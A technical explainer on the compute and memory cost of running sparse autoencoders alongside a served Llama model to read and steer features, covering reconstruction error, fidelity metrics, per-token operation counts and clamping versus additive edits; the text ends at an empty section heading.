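# The inference cost of running sparse autoencoders with a served language model to read and steer features

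## Background: served language models, sparse autoencoders and feature steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, called a dictionary. Many dictionary entries track something a person can name, such as physics, flattery of the user or a pirate's way of talking. Raising or lowering an entry while the model is generating changes the text. Most SAE research runs on slow, flexible code, with no live users waiting for a response. Running an SAE beside a model that serves live requests uses extra GPU time and memory, and may also rule out some of the optimisations that keep serving costs low. The amount of overhead depends mostly on what the company uses the dictionary for.

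### The residual stream and the dictionary

Language models such as Meta's Llama family are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that the vector has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 70B is a later model with the same architecture, so its vector also has 8,192 entries.

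A single entry of this vector seldom means anything by itself. The usual explanation is that a model represents many more concepts than the vector has entries, and therefore stores each concept as a direction that runs across many entries at once. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which the interpretability company published in September 2024, concedes that this is still largely an intuition outside toy models, although the success of SAEs offers it some support. An SAE tries to recover the directions. It takes the activation x at one point in the model, usually the residual stream after a chosen layer, and does two things with it:

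h = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into h, a much longer vector whose entries are called latents. Each latent has its own row in the matrix W_enc. To compute the latents, the SAE takes the dot product of each row with x, adds a bias and applies the function f, which sets most latents to zero. The second line is the decoder, which computes the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to x̂, and x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed offset. A feature is the concept that a latent appears to track. The reconstruction never matches x exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

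A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and its expansion factor is the width divided by the length of x. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per token. Goodfire trained its SAE to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus β times the sum of the latents' absolute values, so a larger β lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction.

SAEs use several versions of f. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a threshold; *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports thresholds of about 0.33 and 0.36 for two SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the others, which fixes L0 in advance. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses it to train dictionaries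 of 131,072 latents with k set to 64.

The choice of activation function matters for serving. With ReLU or JumpReLU, software can compute one latent from its encoder row alone, but with TopK it has to compute every latent to find the k largest. Goodfire chose ReLU because it worried that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries contain latents that fire on a very large share of tokens.

Dictionary widths vary widely. *Llama Scope* (2024) lists widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for its own Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, up to 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionaries, and up to 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The encoder and decoder matrices both grow in proportion to the width. A 16-million-latent dictionary on a residual stream of 8,192 entries would hold more than 260 billion weights, almost four times as many as Llama 3.3 70B. A dictionary that large would be hard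 to run on a production server, and those used in practice with open models are far smaller.

### Steering with one latent

For example, a latent that tracks pirate talk is normally zero while the model answers a question about astronomy. To steer the model, software multiplies the latent's decoder column by a strength and adds the result to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The remaining layers then process the altered vector. The software repeats this for every token the model generates, and the model answers the astronomy question in pirate talk.

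Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (December 2024) shows the effect of steering at different strengths. The company raised a pirate-related latent while the model described the Andromeda Galaxy, and had Claude, Anthropic's model, score the answers for coherence and piracy. Some pirate speech appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style shifted completely at around 0.5. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1, many were wrong, with distances and speeds reduced to nautical scale and given in units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the answer scored well because Claude had not been instructed to check facts.

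The useful range of strengths can be narrow, and it differs between latents. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) calibrated the strength separately for each latent they tested, because weak boosts did almost nothing and strong ones produced repetitive nonsense. This calibration takes the operator some effort before deployment but adds nothing to the time per token.

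### How a server runs a model

A served model stays in GPU memory and answers requests as they arrive. An inference engine schedules the work, and vLLM and SGLang are two of the leading open-source engines. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes what these engines do well, because the company had to modify SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

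The engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Attention, the operation through which a token draws on earlier tokens, needs two vectors (a key and a value) for every earlier token at every layer. The engine keeps these in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token of every open request, and once it is full, new requests have to wait.

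Prefill and decode speeds are limited by different hardware constraints. Each weight in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and a current data-centre GPU can do roughly two or three hundred such operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. During prefill of a long prompt, the GPU fetches a weight once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode of a single request, it uses each fetched weight on only one token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The same applies to an SAE, which consists mainly of two large matrices. In decode, most of the time needed to run it is spent fetching those matrices, and the multiplications add almost none.

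Serving engines normally batch requests from many users. If 50 users are waiting for their next token, the engine can fetch each weight once and use it 50 times, and the step takes only slightly longer than it would for one user. With continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch at every step, so new requests don't have to wait for the longest answer to finish. During prefill, the engine joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one flat array, and it may also split a long prompt into chunks that go through the model separately. Code that reads or edits activations therefore has to track which rows belong to which request.

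Large models are usually served on more than one GPU. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 GB. *Your LLM, Your Style* fitted that model's predecessor onto a single Nvidia H200 with about 141 GB of memory, which works for research but leaves little room for a KV cache. A production server will usually use tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights, computes a partial result and then exchanges it with the others. Until that exchange, no GPU has the complete activation. Goodfire therefore captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had merged their results, when each one held the full vector. Engines also speed up decode by replaying recorded sequences of GPU operations, known as CUDA graphs, which are awkward to combine with code that acts only some of the time.

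Operators track three main numbers. Time to first token is the wait between a request and the start of the answer, and it consists mainly of queueing and prefill. Inter-token latency is the time between successive tokens after that. Throughput is the number of tokens the whole server handles per second, which determines how many GPUs a given amount of traffic needs.

Suppose a server decodes 64 requests together at 25 milliseconds per step. Each user gets 40 tokens a second, and the server produces 2,560. If an SAE adds one millisecond to each step, a 300-token answer takes about 0.3 seconds longer, which few users would notice. Throughput drops by 4%, to about 2,460 tokens a second, and the operator loses that share of capacity on every GPU all day. If the SAE also takes memory from the KV cache and the batch shrinks to 56 requests, throughput falls to around 2,150, assuming the step still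 takes 26 milliseconds. The lost memory would then reduce throughput about three times as much as the added time.

### Two dictionaries as a worked example

Goodfire has released two SAEs that suit estimates of inference cost because they are public, work with ordinary chat models, and powered Ember, the company's commercial hosted steering service. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) places the 70B model's SAE at layer 50, with an L0 of 121, and the 8B model's at layer 19, with an L0 of 91.

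The announcement doesn't give the dictionaries' widths, but other sources do. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 65,536 latents for the larger dictionary. The size of the weights file is consistent with that figure. Goodfire's download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, lists a 4.3 GB file of 32-bit numbers. Two matrices of 8,192 by 65,536 hold 1.07 billion weights, which take up 4.29 GB at four bytes each. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the same width for the smaller dictionary, which is 16 times the residual stream's 4,096 entries.

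| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 |
| Entries in the residual stream | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Latents | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Expansion factor | 16 | 8 |
| L0 | 91 | 121 |
| Share of latents active on a token | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Weights in both matrices | 0.54 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Size at 32 bits | 2.1 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Size at 16 bits | 1.1 GB | 2.1 GB |

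The smaller dictionary adds nearly 7% to the parameter count of the 8B model, while the larger one adds about 1.5% to that of the 70B model. Sparsity also saves less computation than one might expect from the table. With 121 latents active, the decoder needs only 121 of its 65,536 columns, but the encoder has to use all of its rows to find the active latents.

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the public 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the public 70B one. These percentages include both harmful features and dead ones, which never fire. The 70B file is still as large as the full width requires, so presumably the removed features still take up space in the matrices and their removal doesn't reduce the compute or memory needed to run the dictionary.

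### Reading features and changing them

An operator might use a served dictionary to show which features are active or to change them. Showing them requires the encoder but not the decoder. Jiang and colleagues used the 70B dictionary only for this purpose. They ran documents through the model, recorded each latent's highest value in each document, and compared the resulting profiles across datasets. They found, for example, that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other frontier models. Methods that use only language models cost two to eight times as much for the same comparison. Because the text already exists, this kind of analysis can run entirely in prefill. Goodfire did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, skipping the decode phase and collecting activations at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs.

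Changing features can take far less compute and memory than reading them, or just as much, depending on the edit. Adding the pirate direction requires only one decoder column, which is 8,192 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at 32 bits, out of a 4.3 GB file. The rest of the dictionary can stay on disk. The direction can also come from a different layer's SAE. McKenzie and colleagues took directions from Goodfire's layer-50 SAE and added them at layer 33, where the results were better. Switching a latent off also requires the encoder, because the software must subtract the latent's current value, which the encoder computes.

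Steering and reading also have different timing requirements. A steering edit has to finish before the next layer can start, on every token, so any delay adds directly to inter-token latency. A reading that only feeds a dashboard can arrive some milliseconds late without harm, so the engine can compute it while generation continues.

Many applications involve both reading and steering features. Bohacek and colleagues identified latents in the 8B dictionary whose values rose steadily as answers became more sycophantic, then used them to detect and suppress sycophancy. It is less clear whether one dictionary can do both jobs well. In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with narrow, very sparse SAEs near the middle of the model, whereas classification probably benefits from wider ones at early or late layers. An operator following this advice literally would serve two dictionaries and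 use the wider one, which takes more resources to run, only for reading.

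## Reconstruction error and how a steered activation is put back into the model

Changing a latent has no effect until software converts the latents back into a residual-stream vector and passes it to the next layer. The simplest way is to run the decoder on the edited latents and pass on the result. This discards the reconstruction error, so many steering methods add it back. Adding it back protects the quality of the output and greatly reduces the compute needed for most edits, but part of an unwanted concept can then survive an attempt to remove it.

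### Two ways to return the activation

Let e be the reconstruction error, so that x = x̂ + e, and suppose an edit changes the latents from h to h_new. The software can substitute the edited reconstruction for the original activation:

x_new = W_dec h_new + b_dec

Or it can also add the error left over from the unedited activation:

x_new = W_dec h_new + b_dec + e

Goodfire chose the second option for its 2024 demo of a steerable Llama 3 8B, so that an edit would not change anything the SAE hadn't captured. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which switches the output language of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, uses the same method. It encodes the activation, changes the latents, decodes them, then adds the original error.

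Since e equals x − W_dec h − b_dec, the second formula simplifies to:

x_new = x + W_dec (h_new − h)

The decoder's offset cancels, and so does the contribution of every latent that the edit leaves unchanged. If only latent i changes, the software multiplies column i of the decoder by the new value minus the old one and adds the result to x. If no latent changes, x stays exactly the same. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* writes its edits in this form, adding the decoded change in a group of 6 or 12 latents to the original activation. Code that decodes everything and then adds e back gives the same answer apart from rounding. At 16 bits, that rounding can alter the last digits of an activation even when no edit was intended, which is another reason to use the shorter formula.

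The edit simplifies further if the software adds a fixed amount α to latent i, whatever its current value. Then h_new − h is α, and the edit becomes x + α d_i, where d_i is the latent's decoder column. This is additive steering, as in the earlier pirate example. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on seven of its own models, steers this way, using a positive α to strengthen a feature and a negative α to weaken it. In one of its examples, the model kept switching to Chinese while answering an English prompt, and weakening a Chinese-language feature stopped it.

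The four-step recipe in *Multilingual Steering by Design* reduces to the same thing. It adds a fixed vector of latent changes to every token, with one strength for Llama and another for Gemma, so the decoded change is also the same for every token. A server could store that decoded change and not run the SAE at all. *What Remains After Concept Erasure* (2026) points out the same cancellation in image generators, and adds that the direction still depends on the dictionary. A poor dictionary can still supply a poor direction, even though its reconstruction error cancels.

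The derivation assumes a linear decoder, and a server also has to account for any rescaling around the SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scales every activation to unit length before encoding it, so a server using such an SAE has to multiply the decoded change by the activation's original length. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's SAE suite for its Gemma 3 models, avoids this step by using one fixed scale for all tokens and folding it into the weights after training.

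### A three-dimensional example

This example uses a residual stream with three entries and a dictionary with two latents, though a real dictionary has more latents than the stream has entries. The function f is ReLU and the decoder's offset is zero. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 0, 0), a bias of −0.2 and the decoder column (1, 0, 0). Latent 2 has no bias, and its encoder row and decoder column are both (0, 0.6, 0.8).

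Let x be (2, 2, 1). The encoder gives latent 1 a value of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and latent 2 a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The reconstruction is then

x̂ = 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 1.2, 1.6)

and the error is e = (0.2, 0.8, −0.6). Its squared length is 1.04, against 9 for x, so the SAE misses about 12% of the activation by that measure. Suppose latent 1 tracks pirate talk. The two methods give:

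| Edit to latent 1 | Edited reconstruction only | Error added back |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.8, 1.2, 1.6) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Set to 0 | (0, 1.2, 1.6) | (0.2, 2, 1) |
| Set to 5 | (5, 1.2, 1.6) | (5.2, 2, 1) |

In the middle column, the second and third entries are wrong in every row, although no edit changed them. In the right-hand column, they keep their original values. The short formula gives the same results. For example, setting latent 1 to 0 changes it by −1.8, and (2, 2, 1) − 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.2, 2, 1). The remaining 0.2 is pirate talk that the encoder didn't capture, so the edit didn't remove it.

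### What dropping the error costs

Researchers usually measure the damage from substitution as a rise in language-model loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the token that comes next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, and the loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

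Substitution also clearly degrades open models newer than GPT-4. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK dictionaries with k set to 64 on the middle layers of ten models. Substitution raised the loss by 0.080 nats for Gemma 2 9B, 0.089 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.115 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A rise of 0.089 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 8.5% less probability, as a geometric average over tokens. These dictionaries were only four times as wide as the residual stream and had fairly short training runs, so a better one would probably do less damage. Still, a server that used substitution would make worse predictions on every token that went through the SAE, including tokens from users who had asked for no steering.

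The effect of substitution on the loss also depends on where the SAE reads the model. McDougall and colleagues found that substitution consistently raised the loss more in the residual stream than at the outputs of attention or the feed-forward blocks (the other main component of each layer), even though the SAEs missed a similar share of the variance in all three places. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything the later layers receive, while each of the other outputs is only one contribution to it. SAEs used for steering are usually placed in the residual stream, where substitution raises the loss most.

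Substituting SAE reconstructions at several layers raises the loss further. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, at the same time. The lowest loss was 2.398 nats, against 2.260 for the unmodified model, with 320 active latents per token at each layer. Each SAE in this test received the clean activation for its layer, whereas on a live server the later SAEs would receive activations that the earlier ones had already distorted. *ReSAE* also found that the combined damage from ordinary SAEs was far from the sum of the damage at each layer, especially with few active latents. If the reconstruction error is added back, an SAE that makes no edit leaves the activation unchanged, so an operator can attach SAEs to many layers without accumulating reconstruction damage.

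### Fidelity and other scores

A published SAE often comes with a fidelity score in place of the raw rise in loss. Goodfire defines fidelity as

fidelity = (l_SAE − l) / (l_ablated − l)

where l is the loss of the untouched model, l_SAE is the loss with the SAE inserted, and l_ablated is the loss with the SAE's output set to zero. Despite the name, 0 is a perfect score on this formula and 1 means that the SAE is no better than a vector of zeros. Other work usually reports one minus this quantity, under the name "loss recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) both do, so their perfect score is 1.

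The normalisation makes the dictionary look better than it is, because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed and so makes the denominator very large. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12. An SAE that adds 0.09 nats then recovers 99.1% of the loss, and one that adds four times as much still recovers 96.4%. The OpenAI SAE that raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute scored 98.2% on this scale. Gao and colleagues put that number in a footnote and argued for the compute comparison instead. For an operator deciding whether to drop the reconstruction error e, the raw rise in loss is a better guide.

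The share of variance explained can be even more misleading. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values, often on the first token. One direction can then hold up to 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction. The effect is weaker in published suites. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as large when the main direction is left out.

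Delisle and Tan address this by removing that direction before passing the activation to the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This cut the damage from substitution in Qwen from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In effect, they kept the original activation in one direction and used the SAE for the rest. Adding e back does the same for every direction.

### Why a wider dictionary doesn't remove the error

Gao and colleagues found that missing latents don't account for all of the error, so widening the dictionary can't eliminate it. Their formula for the error of a fully trained SAE on GPT-4 has one term that shrinks as the dictionary widens and another that depends only on k. With k at 128, the formula gives an unexplained share of 36% for 65,536 latents, 23% for 16 million, and 18% for an infinitely wide dictionary. Going from 65,536 latents to 16 million multiplies the SAE's weights by 256 but removes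 only about a third of the error.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a matrix that predicts the error vector from the original activation, for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They called this the linear part of the error and the remainder the nonlinear part. As dictionaries got wider at a fixed L0, the linear part shrank, which makes sense if it contains features that the smaller dictionaries had no room for. The nonlinear part stayed about the same size across a very wide range of widths in the middle layers, and fell a little in some other layers.

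Several further results suggest that the nonlinear part is hard to remove. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well than a matching SAE reconstructed the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents cut the total error by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. These results don't prove that the nonlinear part is impossible to learn. The flat trend was observed in existing dictionaries, and Engels and colleagues had to assume that it continues at larger widths.

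Later work has reduced the error but not eliminated it. Engels and colleagues had suggested giving SAEs a side channel that carries a few directions directly, and Delisle and Tan tested one that carries a single direction. It cut the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. Their standard dictionaries had missed 12–33% of the variance there. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* replaces f with a learned curve, which lowered the error at the same L0 in all eight comparisons across three models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 trains a few of its dictionaries in a final round to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. McDougall and colleagues still list truly nonlinear features as an open problem.

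Goodfire similarly said that its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary captures only a fraction of the model's computation, partly because of limited training data. A wider dictionary would therefore do little to reduce the damage from substitution. Keeping the reconstruction error e avoids that damage completely on unedited tokens and needs no extra memory.

### When suppression is incomplete

Keeping the error also keeps any part of a concept that the SAE missed. In the worked example, this was the 0.2 left in the first entry after the software set latent 1 to zero. This probably happens often in real dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty because, as Gao and colleagues note, the penalty pulls all active latents toward zero. The latent's value is then too low for the amount of the concept in the activation, so zeroing the latent subtracts too little. The problem matters much less for amplification,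 because an operator who sets the latent to 5 and gets 5.2 can choose a lower strength.

One response is to set the latent below zero. Goodfire's demo let users choose any value between the highest seen in its labelling data and the negative of that value. A ReLU encoder never outputs a negative number, but the formula still works with one. In the example, setting latent 1 to −0.2 brings the first entry to exactly 0, while setting it to −1.8 overshoots to −1.6. A negative setting also subtracts from the activations of tokens where the latent was off, unless the software applies the edit only when the latent fires.

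Another option is to subtract the activation's entire component along the decoder column, regardless of the latent value the encoder computes. This would remove the full 2 in the example. But the columns in a real dictionary are not all orthogonal, so the edit would also remove part of what other latents contribute.

Setting one feature to a negative value, even a well-chosen one, may not prevent a behaviour. Goodfire found that strengthening a behaviour normally took only one feature, but preventing one often took negative values on several. Its dictionaries contain "echo features", which fire on similar inputs. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage them, because it is the same for two latents at half strength as for one at full strength. If two echoes in the example each held half of the 1.8, zeroing one would leave 1.1 in the first entry. Goodfire also suggested that later layers may restore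 a feature that an edit has removed, an effect known as self-repair. A related conjecture is that some features are spread over several layers, so layers after the SAE write the rest of the feature back. Goodfire didn't test these explanations separately.

Dropping the error term e wouldn't solve the problem of concepts spread over several latents. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed single features in an image classifier and compared the results with those from the unedited SAE reconstruction. The score for the correct aircraft type fell by only 0.098 on average, because other features carried much of the same evidence. A result from a vision model is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but the same difficulty would arise wherever a dictionary splits a concept across latents.

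Suppression can work well with the error kept if the software edits enough of the right latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Zeroing nine latents together at the last token of the prompt, with e added back, cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. An operator who wants to block a behaviour should therefore plan to edit a group of latents and test them together.

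A common way to choose the group is to zero each latent in turn and rank them by how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan found that in models with one dominant direction, the top of this ranking consists mostly of latents that jointly rebuild that direction. Each of these latents also adds unrelated components that the others cancel, so zeroing one raises the loss by leaving those components uncancelled. Keeping e does not prevent this, because the edit still removes the latent's whole decoder column. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match when they trained the SAE again from a different random start. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the top 50 that recurred between training runs depended on the type of SAE. It was 56% with TopK and 97% with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design that Goodfire used.

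## How much of the dictionary each kind of edit must run

After an operator chooses which latents to edit, the computation per token depends mostly on how many latents' current values the edit requires. Adding a fixed amount of the pirate direction requires no latent values, while setting the pirate latent to zero requires only that latent's value. Research code sometimes computes every latent, although for most dictionaries a calculation tens of thousands of times smaller gives the same output.

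### Counting the operations

Let F be the dictionary's width, d the length of the residual stream and m the number of latents that the edit changes. A multiply-add is one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations. Each encoder row and each decoder column holds d numbers, so using one takes d multiply-adds per token. The last column of the table applies the formulas to an edit of one latent in Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, where d is 8,192 and F is 65,536. It leaves out biases and activation functions, which add very little.

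| Edit | Multiply-adds per token | One latent, 70B dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Encode all latents and decode all latents | 2Fd | 1,073,741,824 |
| Encode all latents, then add a change along m decoder columns | Fd + md | 536,879,104 |
| Encode only the m edited latents, then add a change along their columns | 2md | 16,384 |
| Add a fixed direction without encoding | d | 8,192 |
| Fold a fixed direction into an existing bias | 0 | 0 |

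Computing one encoder row takes about 16,000 floating-point operations, and the full encoder takes about 1.07 billion. Llama 3.3 70B needs roughly 70 billion multiply-adds per token, or 140 billion operations, so the full encoder adds a little under 1% to the arithmetic and a clamp on one latent adds practically nothing. The full encoder and the single-latent clamp differ much less in time than in arithmetic, because every GPU operation takes some microseconds to launch, no matter how little arithmetic it does.

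The kind of edit that takes the most computation is common in research. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp one latent of a Gemma 2 dictionary on every token. They encode the activation, decode it to find the reconstruction error, replace one latent's value, decode again and add the error back. Code that follows their equations exactly as written multiplies by a full matrix three times, which takes 3Fd multiply-adds. Everything except one decoder column then cancels, as the difference form of the edit shows. The wasted computation matters little in an offline experiment, but a server would repeat it for every token.

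A server needs the whole reconstruction only if it replaces the activation with that reconstruction. Even then, it can skip the decoder columns of inactive latents, which cuts the decoder's computation from 537 million multiply-adds to about one million.

When the server already computes all the latents for another purpose, such as a dashboard, it makes sense to encode everything and then change a few columns. The edit then adds only md multiply-adds. Otherwise, encoding only the edited latents always takes less compute. Clamping 50 latents this way takes 819,200 multiply-adds, or 0.15% of the full encoder's total. The server can copy those 50 rows and columns into two small matrices and leave the rest of the dictionary off the GPU.

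Additive steering doesn't use the encoder. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used it to find latents that make a model repeat itself, scoring the steered text for repetition. Adding several directions takes no more computation than adding one if their relative strengths are fixed, because the server can sum them in advance. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found that usually fewer than five latents are specific to a language, and they steer a model's output language with a weighted sum of decoder directions.

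Goodfire described the `variant.set(feature_id, z)` call in its programming interface as increasing the selected feature's value, which would make it an addition, although the name suggests a clamp.

### Which latents software can compute alone

With ReLU, the value of latent i is max(0, w_i · x + b_i), where w_i is its encoder row and b_i its bias. The formula includes no other latent, so in the earlier three-dimensional example, software can find latent 1's value of 1.8 without computing latent 2. JumpReLU only adds a comparison with the latent's own threshold.

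Some SAEs need an extra step before encoding x. If the SAE subtracts the decoder's offset from x, an engineer can fold the subtraction into b_i once, before deployment. If it scales x to unit length, the server has to compute the length of x, which takes another d multiply-adds per token.

A TopK latent's value depends on all the other latents, so its own encoder row isn't enough to determine it. Suppose the row gives 3, but the latent isn't among the k largest on this token, so its actual value is zero. Clamping it to 5 should add 5 times the decoder column, but code that computed only that row would add 2 times the column.

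Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training avoids this problem, but it can change which latents are active. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold reconstructed activations as well as TopK when it left fewer latents active than in training, but did worse when it left more. The gap disappeared for dictionaries trained with Multi-TopK, a variant that generalises better to larger values of k. But for an edit that keeps the reconstruction error, overall reconstruction quality matters less than whether the threshold activates the edited latent on the same tokens as TopK. An operator can check this offline by running the full dictionary on sample text and counting the tokens where the two differ.

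BatchTopK would cause a worse problem if a server ran it the way it runs in training. It limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, which under continuous batching would include other users' tokens, so the same request could get a different answer depending on traffic.

In practice, trained BatchTopK dictionaries use a fixed threshold at inference instead of selecting latents across the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, average the smallest positive latent value from each of a number of batches and use the result as the threshold for every latent, which makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE at inference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same switch. A server can therefore compute a single BatchTopK latent from its own row, as long as it loads the threshold along with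 the weights. This applies to the 131,072-latent dictionaries in *Your LLM, Your Style*, where computing one row instead of all of them saves twice as much as in Goodfire's dictionaries.

Subtracting the activation's whole component along the decoder direction also removes a concept, and it works with any activation function because it doesn't use the encoder. It takes 2d multiply-adds, the same as a single-latent clamp. When Wong and colleagues removed two language-specific directions per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose substantially on text in the target language and hardly at all on other languages. Removing the English directions, however, had almost no effect even on English text.

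### When adding can't replace clamping

Additive steering is simpler than clamping and takes half as much compute, but it can't replace clamping everywhere. Clamping latent i to c adds (c − h_i) times its decoder column, an amount that varies from token to token, so a fixed addition matches it only where h_i happens to have the right value. The table shows how much of the column each edit adds.

| Latent's value before the edit | Clamp to 5 | Add 5 | Clamp to 0 | Subtract 2 |
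|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 | −2 |
| 1.8 | +3.2 | +5 | −1.8 | −2 |
| 6 | −1 | +5 | −6 | −2 |

For amplification, clamping a latent and adding to it have the same effect wherever the latent is off. A pirate latent is off at the start of an answer about astronomy, so clamping it to 5 and adding 5 give the same first token. The encoder reads the activation before the edit, and an edit at one layer can affect later tokens' activations at that layer only through the words the model has already written. Once the model has written some pirate talk, the latent starts to fire by itself. Additive steering still adds the full 5, whereas clamping adds only the difference between 5 and the latent's own value.

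When the Hugging Face user dlouapre steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower, clamping one latent at layer 15 produced more references to the tower than adding its direction at the same strength, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. Adding had worked better in earlier tests on Gemma models. dlouapre suggests that clamping may prevent excessive activations, or may counteract other features that suppress the concept. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a clamp on a ReLU latent. The latent never falls below zero, so clamping it to c never adds more than c. A clamp on the activation's component along the decoder direction could add more, because that component can be negative. The comparison covers one concept and one model, so it doesn't show which method is better in general, but it suggests that an operator should test both before choosing the one that needs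 less compute.

Additive steering is a poor substitute for clamping to zero when suppressing a concept. Subtracting a fixed amount removes too little when the concept is strong, and it changes every token on which the concept is absent, whereas clamping leaves those tokens unchanged.

Conditional edits also need the encoder, though usually only a few of its rows. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from answering questions about dangerous biology. When any of ten chosen latents exceeds 0.05 on a token, their "Refusal Clamp" sets a separate refusal-related latent to −500. Accuracy fell from 58.6% to 27.2% on the dangerous questions (guessing would score 25%) and from 57.1% to 53.5% on a set of harmless subjects.

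This edit needs ten encoder rows for the test, plus one row and one column for the refusal latent. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 entries, so the total is about 28,000 multiply-adds on a token where the edit applies. The full encoder for the 16,384-latent dictionary takes about 38 million. A fixed addition could not replace this edit, because it would push the model just as hard on every harmless question.

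### Folding an edit into the weights

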